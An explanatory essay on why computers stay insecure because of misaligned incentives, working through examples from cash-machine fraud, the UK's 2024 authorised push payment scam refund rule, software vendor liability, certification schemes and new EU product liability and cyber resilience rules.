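# The economics of information security: how far incentives explain why computers stay insecure

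## The claim that computers stay insecure because of who pays

Information security is the protection of computers, networks and the data on them from people who want to misuse them. The economics of information security studies why that protection often falls short even where engineers know how to provide it, and looks for the answer in who pays when it fails. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson made the central claim in 2001 in *Why Information Security is Hard*, writing that insecurity is "at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to a lack of technical measures.

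Anderson argued against what he called a common view, that better access controls, formal proofs of cryptographic protocols, approved firewalls and better ways of detecting intruders would solve the problem. Sloan's *Economics of Information Security*, a set of teaching slides based on a later talk by Anderson, describes the same outlook. People thought the Internet was insecure because it lacked features such as cryptography, authentication and filtering, so they worked on making those features better and cheaper. This work was reasonable, since protections have to be invented before anyone can use them, but people often neglected to use the ones they had. Microsoft's Windows NT came with access controls, for example, but Anderson observed that they were often irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator privileges.

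His alternative was a general principle, to expect problems wherever the party who could protect a system is not the party who suffers when it fails. In *The Threat*, Anderson later illustrated this with Alice, who guards a system, and Bob, who bears the loss when it fails. He had noticed the pattern in cash-machine fraud, which varied between countries depending on who was liable for it. He also found it in medical payment systems, which insurers pay for rather than hospitals, and which fail to protect patients' privacy whenever it conflicts with the insurer's wish to collect information. Digital signature laws, similarly, move the risk of a forged signature from the bank that built the system to the person who supposedly signed. People can cause these failures without being stupid or malicious, by responding sensibly to the losses they expect to bear.

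AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, ask whether AI safety has the same problem, because the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI developers) decide how much to spend on safety, while outsiders could bear much of the loss from a failure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, makes this argument about security spending, which it predicts will fall far below the efficient level when companies do not coordinate.

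The strength of the claim varies by source. Anderson's "at least as much" allows that technology explains up to half of the trouble. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, wrote that bad incentives cause security failure "at least as often as" bad design. Moore (2024), in *Security Economics*, a guide for the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, goes further, saying that the root cause of a failure is more likely to be economic than technical. In 2001 Anderson offered a mechanism and a set of cases rather than counting a sample of failures by cause, so the proportions are best read as his judgment.

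### The vocabulary

Six terms from economics recur throughout the subject.

- An *externality* is a cost or benefit of someone's action that falls on others and that the actor therefore ignores. Criminals who take over a home computer may use it to send spam, which bothers strangers far more than it bothers the computer's owner.
- *Moral hazard* means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. A cloud provider may skimp on protection if its customers cannot see what it does and would suffer most of the damage from a breach.
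- *Information asymmetry* exists when one side of a deal knows the quality or risk of what it is trading and the other does not. A shopper cannot tell a secure home router from an insecure one and so chooses on price, which makes routers a *market for lemons* (the name comes from used cars), where buyers will not pay for quality and good products disappear.
- A *network effect* exists when a product or standard gains value for each user as more people use it. A company racing to make its operating system the one everybody uses may gain more by shipping early than by shipping something secure.
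- *Free riding* means relying on the protection that others pay for. A firm that neglects its defences against ransomware still benefits when better-defended firms deprive the ransomware gangs of income.
- *Liability* is the legal duty to pay for a loss. If software makers were liable for flaws in their products, a customer who lost money through such a flaw could recover it from the maker.

The amount of free riding to expect depends on how people's efforts combine. Anderson and Moore report an analysis by the economist Hal Varian that distinguishes several cases. Testing software for flaws depends on the sum of everyone's effort, so the people with the most to gain for each euro spent do most of the work and the others free-ride. Writing the software correctly can depend on the most careless programmer. In that case, the person with the least to gain from being careful determines how reliable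 the software is, and adding more programmers makes it less reliable.

### A precaution that nobody buys

Suppose a shopkeeper has a security camera connected to the internet, and a technician will keep its software up to date for 30 euros a year. The updates save her 20 euros a year in expected losses (the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability). They also save strangers 50 euros, because attackers take over such cameras to knock other people's websites offline. Such attacks do happen. In *Understanding Cyber Market Failures*, Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025) recount how teenage hackers disrupted large parts of the North American internet in October 2016 with webcams and similar devices infected by malware called Mirai.

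The updates are worthwhile for society because they cost 30 euros and prevent 70 euros of losses. But they would save the shopkeeper herself only 20 euros, so she declines them, as does every other shopkeeper with the same costs. They therefore underinvest, which means they spend less on protection than would be best once everyone's losses are counted.

A government can change her decision in several ways. The table assumes that the updates prevent all of the losses in question.

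| Arrangement | Her cost with updates | Her cost without updates | Does she buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30 | 20 | No |
| Liability for all of the strangers' losses | 30 | 70 | Yes |
| A subsidy of 15 euros | 15 | 20 | Yes |
| A rule with an expected fine of 25 euros | 30 | 45 | Yes |

Liability makes her pay for the harm to strangers. It doesn't have to cover all of that harm, because she buys the updates once she expects to pay more than 10 of the 50 euros. But suppose the victims trace the camera and sue only one time in ten. Her expected liability is then 5 euros, so the updates save her 25 in total, which is less than they cost, and she still declines them. This is a serious limitation, because tracing and suing are hard when an attack uses a very large number of cameras at once.

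The liable party also need not be the shopkeeper. Economists would put liability on the "least cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply, and Moore points out that this may not be the party at fault. If the camera's manufacturer could build in automatic updates for 3 euros per camera, making the manufacturer liable would provide the same protection at a tenth of the cost.

Any subsidy above 10 euros would also persuade her. Taxpayers would then fund part of the protection, but the subsidy only transfers money from them to her, so society would still gain 40 euros, ignoring the cost of running the scheme.

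A rule leaves the shopkeeper 10 euros worse off and the strangers 50 euros better off. Unlike liability, it applies before any harm occurs and does not require a victim to trace anything, but the regulator has to know a lot. Suppose the updates saved strangers only 5 euros. The rule would force her to spend 30 euros to avoid 25 euros of losses, whereas a fully liable shopkeeper would work that out herself and rightly decline. Moore adds that regulators cannot measure security the way they measure pollution, so they mandate procedures and hope that security follows. A minimum standard can even discourage firms from doing more than the minimum.

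The strangers could also pay her themselves, since they stand to gain 50 euros and she needs only a little over 10. In this example the deal fails because they are scattered, do not know whose camera will attack them, and would each prefer that somebody else paid. Private arrangements do not always fail, though, and Eli Dourado bases an objection partly on this in a Mercatus Center working paper, *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure*. He argues that observing an externality is not enough to infer a market failure, that the alleged failures in cybersecurity are much smaller than they look, and that naive regulation could do more harm than good. His blog post on the paper, *Is there a cybersecurity market failure?*, mentions norms that can substitute for law, and also the "inframarginal" externality. The example would contain one if the updates saved the shopkeeper 35 euros instead of 20,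 because she would then buy them for her own sake. Strangers would still receive 50 euros of benefit that they did not pay for, so the externality would be as large as before, but nobody would have underinvested.

I would not treat the 50 euros as fixed either.

Attackers who find one camera well protected may move to the next. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that an actor who improves its own security can make others more attractive targets. Where that happens, a precaution benefits other people less than it seems to, or even harms them.

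### What would count as evidence

In the example the numbers are given. In a real case nobody can read them off, so an incentive explanation needs support from things one can observe:

1. A known remedy goes unused.
2. The party able to apply the remedy does not bear the loss.
3. Outcomes change when somebody moves the loss.

A known remedy that goes unused rules out the simplest technical explanation, that nobody knew what to do. People who could prevent a loss but don't bear it have a motive for not acting. Neither fact shows that this motive caused the inaction, which can only be tested by seeing what happens when the loss shifts to someone else.

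Industrial control systems run power grids, pipelines and wastewater plants. The devices have very limited security, and best practice is to keep them off the internet, yet Moore cites a researcher who found thousands of them reachable online. Operators save money by managing them remotely, and the public bears part of the cost of a successful attack. This fits the claim, because the operators could disconnect the devices but would bear only part of the loss if they were attacked. But Moore also says that few attacks on such systems have become public. An operator who expects no attack might connect the devices even if it had to pay for all of the damage. The case as described doesn't show whether operators connect them because they expect no attack or because the public would bear part of the cost.

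Comparing countries helps because banks in different countries use similar technology under different rules about who pays for fraud. But countries differ in other ways, so it would be stronger evidence to compare a country that changed its rule with a similar one that didn't. Moore warns that simple comparisons often find more attacks on firms that spend more on security, which can happen because valuable targets spend more or because firms spend after an attack. Firms also prefer to hide incidents, so a law requiring disclosure can raise the number of recorded breaches even while the true number falls.

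It would count against an incentive explanation if parties who bear the whole loss were just as insecure as parties who bear none of it, or if moving the loss onto someone able to act changed nothing. It would also count against it if security improved sharply when a new tool arrived, with no change in who pays, or if the unused remedy cost more than it would save everyone combined, since leaving it unused would then be sensible. A breach alone is weak evidence for either side, because some breaches would cost more to prevent than to suffer.

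Anderson himself gave one explanation that does not depend on who pays. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in a large program, while the defender has to find them all, and this would be true even if the defender bore the whole loss.

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) treats the role of bad incentives as long established in security economics. Healey and colleagues, writing for policymakers in 2025, called the literature on cyber market failures thin and mostly anecdotal. Both can be right, because researchers may have established that bad incentives make computers less secure without having good measurements of how much. A regulator deciding how much cost to impose needs to know the size of that effect.

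To test the claim on a particular case, we can ask who could have prevented the harm, who paid for it, what anyone changed, and what followed. The operators of industrial control systems could have prevented the harm, and they would share the losses from an attack with the public. There is less evidence on the last two questions because, by Moore's account, governments have relied mostly on voluntary action and partnerships with industry, and so have seldom changed who bears the loss.

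## Card and bank-transfer fraud: what happens when banks bear the loss

Around 1990, if a customer denied making a cash-machine withdrawal, a US bank had to refund her unless it could prove her wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was close to impossible because the bank held the records. Anderson, whose *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) examined how cash-machine fraud happened in practice, found that US banks, despite their greater liability, spent less on security than British banks and also suffered less fraud.

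Most of the thieves he described exploited mistakes in how banks ran their systems, and few had broken any cryptography. Some watched people type their PINs, picked up their discarded receipts, and copied the account numbers onto blank cards. A bank could have stopped this almost for free by not printing the full account number on receipts. In another case, a bank clerk issued an extra card on a customer's account and used it, and the bank did not believe the customer when she complained.

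Anderson attributed this to moral hazard on the banks' side. Where banks dismissed complaints, staff had little reason to investigate them, so mistakes went uncorrected. US banks had to pay for their mistakes, so they had a reason to find them. This would also explain how a bank could spend more and get less for it, since it didn't know what was going wrong.

The comparison covers only four countries, which differ in other ways, and it doesn't follow any of them through a change in liability rules. Recording errors probably bias it against Anderson's argument, though. Where complaints fail, some victims give up and their losses go unrecorded, while easy refunds attract false claims that can end up in the fraud figures. Both errors would make the US look worse by comparison, yet it still looked better. I think the case is decent evidence that liability mattered, but it doesn't show how much.

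### Chip cards

The move to chip-and-PIN cards changed both the technology and who paid for fraud. The older cards carried a magnetic stripe that criminals could copy, and customers signed for purchases. When somebody forged a signature in a shop, the bank that had issued the card usually paid. From 2005, if somebody used a counterfeit of a chip card in a British shop that had not installed a chip terminal, the loss fell on the shop's bank, which could pass it on to the shop. Shops already bore much of the loss on telephone and internet orders.

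The move from signatures to PINs also weakened customers' position in disputes. A customer could point to a forged signature, but a bank whose records showed the correct PIN could argue that she had made the payment herself or been careless with the PIN. In 2010 Murdoch, Drimer, Anderson and Bond showed in *Chip and PIN is Broken* that such records could be wrong. They placed a device between a stolen card and the terminal that made the terminal accept any PIN.

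Fraud with lost and stolen cards fell after the change to chip cards. But the new cards still had a magnetic stripe, so counterfeiters copied the stripe and used the copies abroad, in machines that did not read chips. Other fraudsters moved to internet and telephone orders, where a chip offers no protection. Total British card fraud dipped, then rose to a peak in 2008 before falling again.

None of this evidence separates the effect of incentives from the effect of technology very well. The chip made a card harder to copy no matter who paid for fraud. Liability probably had more effect on adoption, because a shop that bore none of the loss would have had little reason to buy a new terminal.

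### The British refund rule

British law protects victims when a criminal uses their card or account without permission. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, found that customers get a full refund in more than 98% of these cases, according to FF News. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal posing as the victim's bank, a seller or a lover persuades her to send the money herself. Because she authorised the transfer, her bank generally had no duty to refund her. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, puts consumers' losses from APP scams at £460 million in 2023.

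From 2019 many large banks followed a voluntary code under which the victim's own bank refunded her unless an exception applied, for example because she had ignored a warning. In 2023 members of the code refunded 68% of what their customers lost. Other firms, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee, refunded 17%. The firm that received the money generally paid nothing, even though it had provided the account the criminal used.

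Refunds became compulsory on 7 October 2024 for transfers over Faster Payments, the near-instant system behind most British bank transfers. The Bank of England brought in similar rules for CHAPS, which carries very large payments. The main terms are these:

- The sending firm and the receiving firm each pay half of the refund.
- Firms must refund up to £85,000 per claim. The regulator originally proposed £415,000, and Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* reports that it lowered the figure after concerns from parts of the banking industry.
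- The sending firm may deduct an excess of up to £100.
- A firm may refuse a customer who, through gross negligence, disregarded a clear warning, reported the scam late (the limit is 13 months), ignored reasonable questions or would not involve the police.
- Neither the excess nor the negligence exception applies to a vulnerable customer whose vulnerability made it materially harder to protect herself.
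- The rule does not cover international transfers, card payments, payments to crypto exchanges, transfers within one firm, or transfers to an account that the customer controls. It also leaves out ordinary disputes with a seller, and firms can reject false claims.

Suppose a criminal persuades a customer to transfer £100,000. Ignoring the excess, the customer gets £85,000 back, of which the sending and receiving firms pay £42,500 each. She loses the other £15,000 unless her bank chooses to cover it. The sending firm normally has five business days to reimburse her, or up to 35 if it needs more information.

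The incentives changed most for receiving firms, whose share of the loss went from nothing to half. Firms outside the code also became liable for half of what their own customers lost. But a code member that used to refund a victim in full now gets half back from the receiving firm, so the rule can weaken that member's incentive to protect its own customers. Frontier acknowledges this possibility.

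### What happened to the scams

The rule took effect across the whole market at about the same time, so Frontier had no comparison group and compared periods instead. The "before" period is April to December 2023, and the "after" period begins in October 2024. Frontier treated the months between as a transition, because firms knew the final terms by then and may have been preparing for them.

The estimate of losses uses data from 19 firms that together handle about 95% of Faster Payments, scaled up to the whole market. Frontier dated each scam by when the victim sent the money rather than when she complained. It counted only scams that victims reported within six months, since recent months would otherwise look quiet merely because some victims had not yet noticed. It then fitted this equation to the monthly totals:

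monthly losses = *a* + *b*₁ × transition + *b*₂ × after + summer effects + error

Here *a* is the usual monthly loss in 2023, adjusted for the season, and "transition" and "after" equal 1 in those periods and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *b*₂ is the average change in monthly losses once the rule was in force. The equation adjusts separately for June, July, August and September because losses peaked every summer. Frontier estimated *b*₂ at minus £6.1 million a month, a fall of 21%, or about £73 million a year.

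Moving the start of the transition by three months in either direction gives a monthly fall of between £5.5 million and £7.0 million. Leaving out the summer adjustments makes the fall larger. The result therefore does not depend much on these choices.

The end of the "after" period is less clear. The technical report gives September 2025, but Frontier Economics' slides, *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), presented a few days later, give June. Frontier collected the data in December 2025, so victims of scams from July onwards had not yet had six months to report them. If the estimate includes those months without a correction, it overstates the fall.

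The bigger assumption is that, without the rule, losses would have stayed at their 2023 level. Frontier thinks they would probably have grown, because people make more payments online and criminals have better AI tools. If so, the rule did more than the estimate suggests. But around the same time, regulators extended a service that checks whether the payee's name matches the account, and a law that took effect on 30 October 2024, three weeks after the rule, gave firms longer to hold suspicious payments. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the rule's effect from the effects of these other protections.

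Frontier therefore also looked at which firms improved. Among the five with the highest rates of incoming fraud before the rule, the value of that fraud as a share of their payments fell by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates saw much smaller changes, and some did not improve. Outgoing fraud followed a similar pattern. This is consistent with firms trying harder when they had more to lose, but some of it would probably have happened anyway, because a firm that criminals happened to target heavily in 2023 was likely to have a lower rate in the next period whatever it did.

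In interviews, one firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment", while another said that it had not "fundamentally led us down a different path". Firms outside the old code were more likely to report significant new action, as expected given their larger change in liability. But before the rule, code members generally received less fraud than other firms did, although neither group had to pay for it. Liability can't explain that difference, and Frontier suggests that the firms had different priorities.

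The fall in the number of scams is less certain than the fall in losses. Scam payments averaged 39,600 a month before the rule and 34,700 after it. A scam involves about 1.7 payments on average, so Frontier estimates that there were about 35,000 fewer scams a year. But scam payments began to climb in April 2025 and reached 44,600 in June, above their 2023 peak. Most of the increase came from low-value scams, especially fake sales. Some firms said that criminals had begun to split large payments into small ones to avoid setting off alarms, so the number of victims may have risen less than the number of payments.

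UK Finance's figures seem to contradict this, since they show APP losses rising by 19% in 2025, to £576 million. UK Finance dates a scam by when the firm closed the claim, and Frontier Economics explains the difference mainly by investment scams, which victims can take 18 months to notice. But those can't be the whole explanation, because without them UK Finance's figures for the second half of 2025 were still 21% higher than for the same half of 2023. Romance scams also surface late, and the increase that began in spring 2025 would have reached the claims by then. So the £73 million may reflect a good first year more than a lasting reduction.

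On balance I think the rule reduced fraud, because the timing, the pattern across firms and the interviews all suggest it did. I am much less certain how much of the £73 million was due to the rule.

### How much victims get back

Published refund rates range from 64% to 97%, mostly because they measure different things. Running figures from the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) cover claims that firms accepted at least in part. In a separate statement, the regulator gives a higher figure for claims within the rule and credits it to Frontier.

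| Source | What it counts | Share refunded |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics | All confirmed scam losses, including some outside the rule, January to September 2025 | 65%, up from 54% before the rule |
| Payment Systems Regulator, running figures | Money lost in accepted claims, October 2024 to March 2026 | 88% (£316 million) |
| Payment Systems Regulator, statement on the evaluation | Claims within the rule | 97% |
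| UK Finance, as Frontier reports it | Personal customers' losses in 2025 | 64%, against 68% in 2023 |

The 88% leaves out claims that firms rejected, so it says little about whether they rejected the right ones. It does include losses below the excess and above the cap, which keep it under 100% even when firms follow the rule exactly. The regulator's statement gives no formula for the 97%, so nobody should read it as a correction of the 88%. (Frontier's technical report also gives 97% as the share of claims that firms closed within 35 business days, which is another matter entirely.)

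The 65% is the most useful of these figures for judging a victim's chances, because it includes losses that firms declined to refund. Former code members refunded 73% after the rule and other firms 35%, and individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%. Some of this variation reflects how firms keep their records and how many of their customers' losses fall outside the rule, but firms also apply the exceptions very differently. UK Finance's series shows no improvement on 2023, though it treats crypto payments and transfers within one firm differently from Frontier's.

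### Do refunds make customers careless?

In the cash-machine case the bank became careless because the customer bore the loss. A refund rule could make customers careless instead. One payment firm told Frontier that people would no longer bother to check a stranger selling expensive trainers online, because the bank would refund them if the shoes never came.

The regulator points out that firms reject only about 3% of claims for lack of care. This is weak evidence about whether customers have become less careful, because firms can reject them only for gross negligence, and customers can become much less careful without being grossly negligent. Firms also disagree about what counts as gross negligence. One rejected 28% of claims by value on this ground, while most large firms rejected fewer than 1% or none. Nobody tracked the figure before the rule, so there is no earlier rate to compare it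 with.

Repeat claims are a better test of whether refunds make people careless. If they do, people who have already received a refund should fall for scams more often. The share of claims from people who had claimed before rose, but the increase began before the rule and does not seem to have sped up afterwards. Frontier could only see repeat claims to the same firm, so it would have missed people who claimed from two banks.

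In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, and people can hardly take risks because of a protection they have never heard of. But 53% of those who had received a refund before were confident of getting their money back another time, against 25% of people who had never been victims, so this kind of risk-taking could grow as more people learn about refunds. Even people who expect their money back have a reason to be careful, because fraud can do harm that a refund doesn't undo. In the same survey, 49% of victims said they trusted other people less afterwards, and only 15% reported no long-term effect.

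There is more reason to suspect customer carelessness in purchase scams. Several firms said that any carelessness would show up first in small purchases, and payments in purchase scams have risen by more than 10% since the rule. The rise could reflect carelessness, but it could also reflect criminals moving to payments that banks find hard to spot. The £100 excess should discourage carelessness here, since it can wipe out the whole refund on a small purchase. Firms outside the old code applied the excess to 93% of claims, while code members applied it to 53%. A good test would be whether purchase scams rose more at firms that waive it.

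False claims are a different problem from carelessness. Suspected false claims rose from about 1,500 a quarter to 2,600, but the whole increase came from firms outside the old code. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as false. The true share is probably higher, because firms often can't prove that a customer lied.

I don't think the evidence supports the objection for large scams, where victims could suffer a lot and many have been manipulated for weeks. The question is open for scams involving small purchases. One firm described its ability to prevent these as "almost non-existent". If that is right, the buyer, who can at least check the seller, may be the least-cost avoider.

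### Fraud that the rule does not cover

Criminals can also respond to the rule by asking for a different kind of payment. Consumers' losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and the number of claims rose from 3,200 to 11,900. The rule may have caused some of this increase, since the timing fits and a criminal who struggles to open a British account can use a foreign one. Even if the rule caused all of the £39 million increase, that would offset only a little over half of the £73 million fall.

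Frontier estimates that losses on payments to crypto exchanges rose from £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. But these losses were already growing before the regulator settled the final terms, and they fell slightly once the rule took effect. Many firms also include crypto scams in their general figures, so much of the increase is already counted in the data behind the £73 million. Scams between two accounts at the same firm rose from under 2,000 cases to nearly 18,000, mostly for small amounts.

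Losses from payments made without the customer's permission barely changed, from £709 million in 2023 to £703 million in 2025. Card fraud rose while fraud through online and telephone banking fell, so there is no sign of a general shift. Banks refund nearly all customers in such cases, but this liability has not eliminated the losses, perhaps because preventing the remaining fraud would cost more than it would save.

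Displacement matters more for the rule's overall value. Frontier estimates that firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims. Higher refunds only move money from firms to victims, so the gain to society is the £73 million of prevented losses, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. A second calculation in Frontier's slides includes the £39 million increase in international scams as a cost and £18 million of savings on scams that victims have yet to report. The result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Without the unreported savings, it is a loss of £10 million to £22 million. In a short summary, *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, Frontier concludes that the benefits "likely" outweigh both the firms' costs and any displacement. I think it is too close to tell, though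 all three calculations leave out the distress that victims avoid.

They also leave out the inconvenience to honest customers. Firms told Frontier that they now freeze more payments and ask more questions. A bank pays half the refund if it lets a scam through, but if it delays somebody's wages, the employee suffers most of the harm. That is an externality too, and it encourages banks to block too many payments. Frontier found little sign of serious harm so far, but it had no comparable figures on how many legitimate payments firms delayed.

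Many scams begin on social media, but the platforms pay none of the refund. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that refunds are not stopping the fraud and that the largest platforms should face the strongest duties to prevent it. Banks have an interest in making this argument, but a platform that removes a fake advertisement can protect everybody who would have seen it, whereas banks have to stop the payments one at a time. The Payment Systems Regulator has also called for technology and telephone companies to do more. In its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), it plans to consult in December 2026 on collecting yearly data about which platforms fraudsters use, but does not propose making the platforms pay.

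## Software sold without liability for its flaws

British banks now cover much of what their customers lose to bank transfer fraud, but software vendors have rarely paid for the losses that flaws in their products cause. A vendor that doesn't bear those losses can gain by selling a product before it is secure and repairing it later. Anderson thought this habit was "perfectly rational behaviour in many markets", though cynics blamed it on Bill Gates's character. On Anderson's view, a more scrupulous manager would have faced the same temptation.

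The first copy of a program may cost millions to produce, while further copies cost almost nothing. If vendors compete only on price, the price therefore falls towards zero. They do better when customers have a reason to stay, such as network effects or *switching costs*, the money and trouble of moving to a rival's product. Both favour the vendor that wins many users first.

Suppose 100,000 customers will all settle on the same accounting program, and each would then have to spend 200 euros to switch to another. Anderson cites a result from network economics that a customer base is worth the total cost of switching it to a competitor, so the winner gains 20 million euros. A vendor that ships now has a 60% chance of winning. If it first takes six months to remove flaws, its chance falls to 40%, so the delay costs it an expected 4 million euros. Repairing the flaws later costs only 1 million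 euros more than removing them first, because one patch serves every customer. The vendor therefore ships now and expects to be 3 million euros better off.

Now suppose the flaws would cost the winner's customers 10 million euros. The vendor can ignore this loss unless customers see the flaws before buying, and so pay less, or make the vendor pay afterwards. Full liability would add an expected 6 million euros to the cost of shipping now, and the vendor would do better to wait. Its rivals would have to face the same liability, since otherwise one of them would ship first and the customers would get flawed software anyway. (Not every delay is worthwhile, of course, because customers also benefit from having a useful program six months earlier.)

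The maker of an operating system has a further reason to neglect security, because it needs other companies to write programs for its system and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson argued that such vendors therefore leave security out, or design it so that users have to manage it. Anderson and Moore add that once a vendor dominates the market, it may build in more security than customers need, in a form that makes it harder for them to leave.

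Vendors could use security technology when it served their interests. Anderson reported that some printer companies used cryptography to recognise rivals' toner cartridges, and that their printers quietly dropped from 1200 to 300 dots per inch when they detected one. Checking a cartridge is much easier than securing an operating system, though, so this is better evidence of vendors' motives than of what they could have achieved.

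### Why buyers do not pay for security

Anderson used the market for lemons to explain why customers often don't reward a vendor for taking more care. Suppose there are 100 good used cars, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who thinks she has an even chance of getting a good car will pay the average, $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on offer. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. Good cars go unsold even though buyers would have paid $3,000 for a car they knew to be good.

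Like the shopper choosing a home router, people buying software can't easily tell how secure it is, so a vendor that spends more on security struggles to recover the cost. Anderson and Moore write that software can be even worse than a lemons market, because the vendor may not know how secure its own product is. In that case, even an honest vendor can tell its customers little about the product's security.

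The comparison with cars is imperfect because a software company sells to the same customers for years and has a reputation to lose, while somebody selling a used car may never meet the buyer again. But reputation only helps if customers can connect a loss to a product, and a person whose card number is stolen usually can't tell which product's flaw exposed it.

Some researchers have proposed using markets to measure security. Anderson and Moore describe a scheme by Rainer Böhme in which traders buy and sell a pair of contracts on a program. One might pay 100 euros if nobody finds a flaw by the end of the year, and the other 100 euros if somebody does. If the first trades at 30 euros, traders think there is roughly a 30% chance that nobody will find a flaw, and software buyers can compare this with the price of the same contract on a rival program. The drawback is that such markets could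 encourage more people to look for flaws.

### Certificates that vendors pay for

A more familiar remedy is to have an expert test the product. The US government evaluated products itself under criteria known as the Orange Book and relied on the results, so it had a reason to be strict. A European scheme, ITSEC, made vendors pay for the evaluation instead, and so did the Common Criteria, the international standard that followed. Vendors could then shop around for the evaluator who asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest. Auditors whom AI companies choose and pay could face the same pressure to be lenient.

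Evaluators needed a licence, and the threat of losing it was supposed to keep them honest. Anderson thought the lack of real sanctions was part of the problem. He had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations and didn't find the Common Criteria approach satisfactory in any of them. Disputed evaluations are probably worse than typical ones, so his experience doesn't show how often certificates misled buyers. Anderson and Moore nonetheless claim that some schemes were so badly run that approved products were less secure than products chosen at random. That could happen if the makers of weak products had the most to gain from a certificate.

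A certificate can also harm the customer who relies on it. Suppose somebody forges her digital signature, and she wants a court to make the vendor release the system's documentation so that she can show the system was at fault. The court may be less willing to order this if the system has a Common Criteria certificate.

### Publishing flaws to force repairs

Researchers who find a flaw can put pressure on the vendor by publishing it, because customers then know their product is vulnerable. Attackers learn about it too, so researchers usually tell the vendor first and publish after a fixed period. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models how a public body can influence the speed and quality of vendors' patches by setting the length of this period.

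Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested whether publicly disclosing flaws pushes vendors to patch them. They combined data from CERT/CC, a US centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors, and SecurityFocus, which published information about flaws. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster. These figures come from the conference version of the study. The team published a journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, in 2010.

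The size of the effect depends on how one adjusts the data. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the team's data for 2001 to 2003 and did not find the expected pattern in the raw times to a patch. The study could still be right, because the flaws that people publish may differ from those they report privately. For example, if people keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors hurry to fix those anyway, a simple comparison will hide the effect of publication.

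Whether publishing flaws is worthwhile depends on more than faster patches. Anderson and Moore report that, in further work, Arora's group found that attacks rose at first after disclosure, while reported vulnerabilities declined over time. They also describe Eric Rescorla's argument that publishing a flaw mostly helps attackers, unless someone else would probably have found it. Andy Ozment later found that people did tend to rediscover the same flaws in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, which supports disclosure at least in that case.

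### Why victims could not make vendors pay

Software licences commonly exclude the vendor's liability for defects or limit it to the price of the product. Under such a limit, a customer who pays 50 euros for a program and loses 5,000 through a flaw gets back at most 50.

A licence binds only those who accept it, so when attackers use other people's cameras to knock a website offline, the site's owner is not bound by the camera maker's terms. But courts in the United States and England generally do not award damages in negligence cases for *pure economic loss*, which is financial loss that does not result from physical injury or damage to property. This is partly because one careless act could otherwise expose a company to claims from an almost unlimited number of people. The rule excludes many losses from insecure software, since the victims usually lose money, sales or working time.

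### Who can claim under the new European rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, removes some of these obstacles. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

The new directive counts software as a product. The recitals, or explanatory notes, in an earlier print of the same law, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), make clear that this includes software that customers use over the internet. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage she suffered, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer cannot exclude or limit this liability in a licence.

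Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table shows how the rules apply to a defective home storage device.

| What happens | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The device starts a fire in the owner's kitchen | Yes |
| The device itself stops working | No |
| Attackers destroy family photos | Yes, for the cost of recovering them, unless a free backup exists |
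| Attackers destroy files that the owner also uses for work | No |
| Attackers publish the photos | No, though data protection law may help |
| Attackers steal a password and take money from a bank account | No, because this is pure economic loss |
| Attackers use the device to knock a shop's website offline | No, because the shop loses only sales |

The directive does more for owners of insecure products than for strangers whom those products harm. In the earlier example of the shopkeeper's camera, strangers lost 50 euros because attackers used such cameras against websites. The directive would not compensate them, so the camera's maker still has little reason to take that loss into account.

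For the losses it covers, the directive makes it riskier for manufacturers to ship early and fix flaws slowly. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective product. A manufacturer that can still supply updates can also be liable if the product becomes unsafe for lack of one. The directive does not require anyone to provide updates, but a company that stops providing them may have to pay for the resulting damage, normally for up to ten years after the product went on the market. A customer who negligently fails to install an update may lose some or all of her compensation, so customers also have a reason to install updates.

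### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, and it relies on rules and fines instead of compensation. Manufacturers have had to report certain flaws and incidents since 11 September 2026, but most of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027 (Mondaq, *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*). As of December 2026, they therefore do not have to meet its requirements for secure design.

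Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and manufacturers must also inform affected users. Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* gives the maximum fine for failing to report as €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

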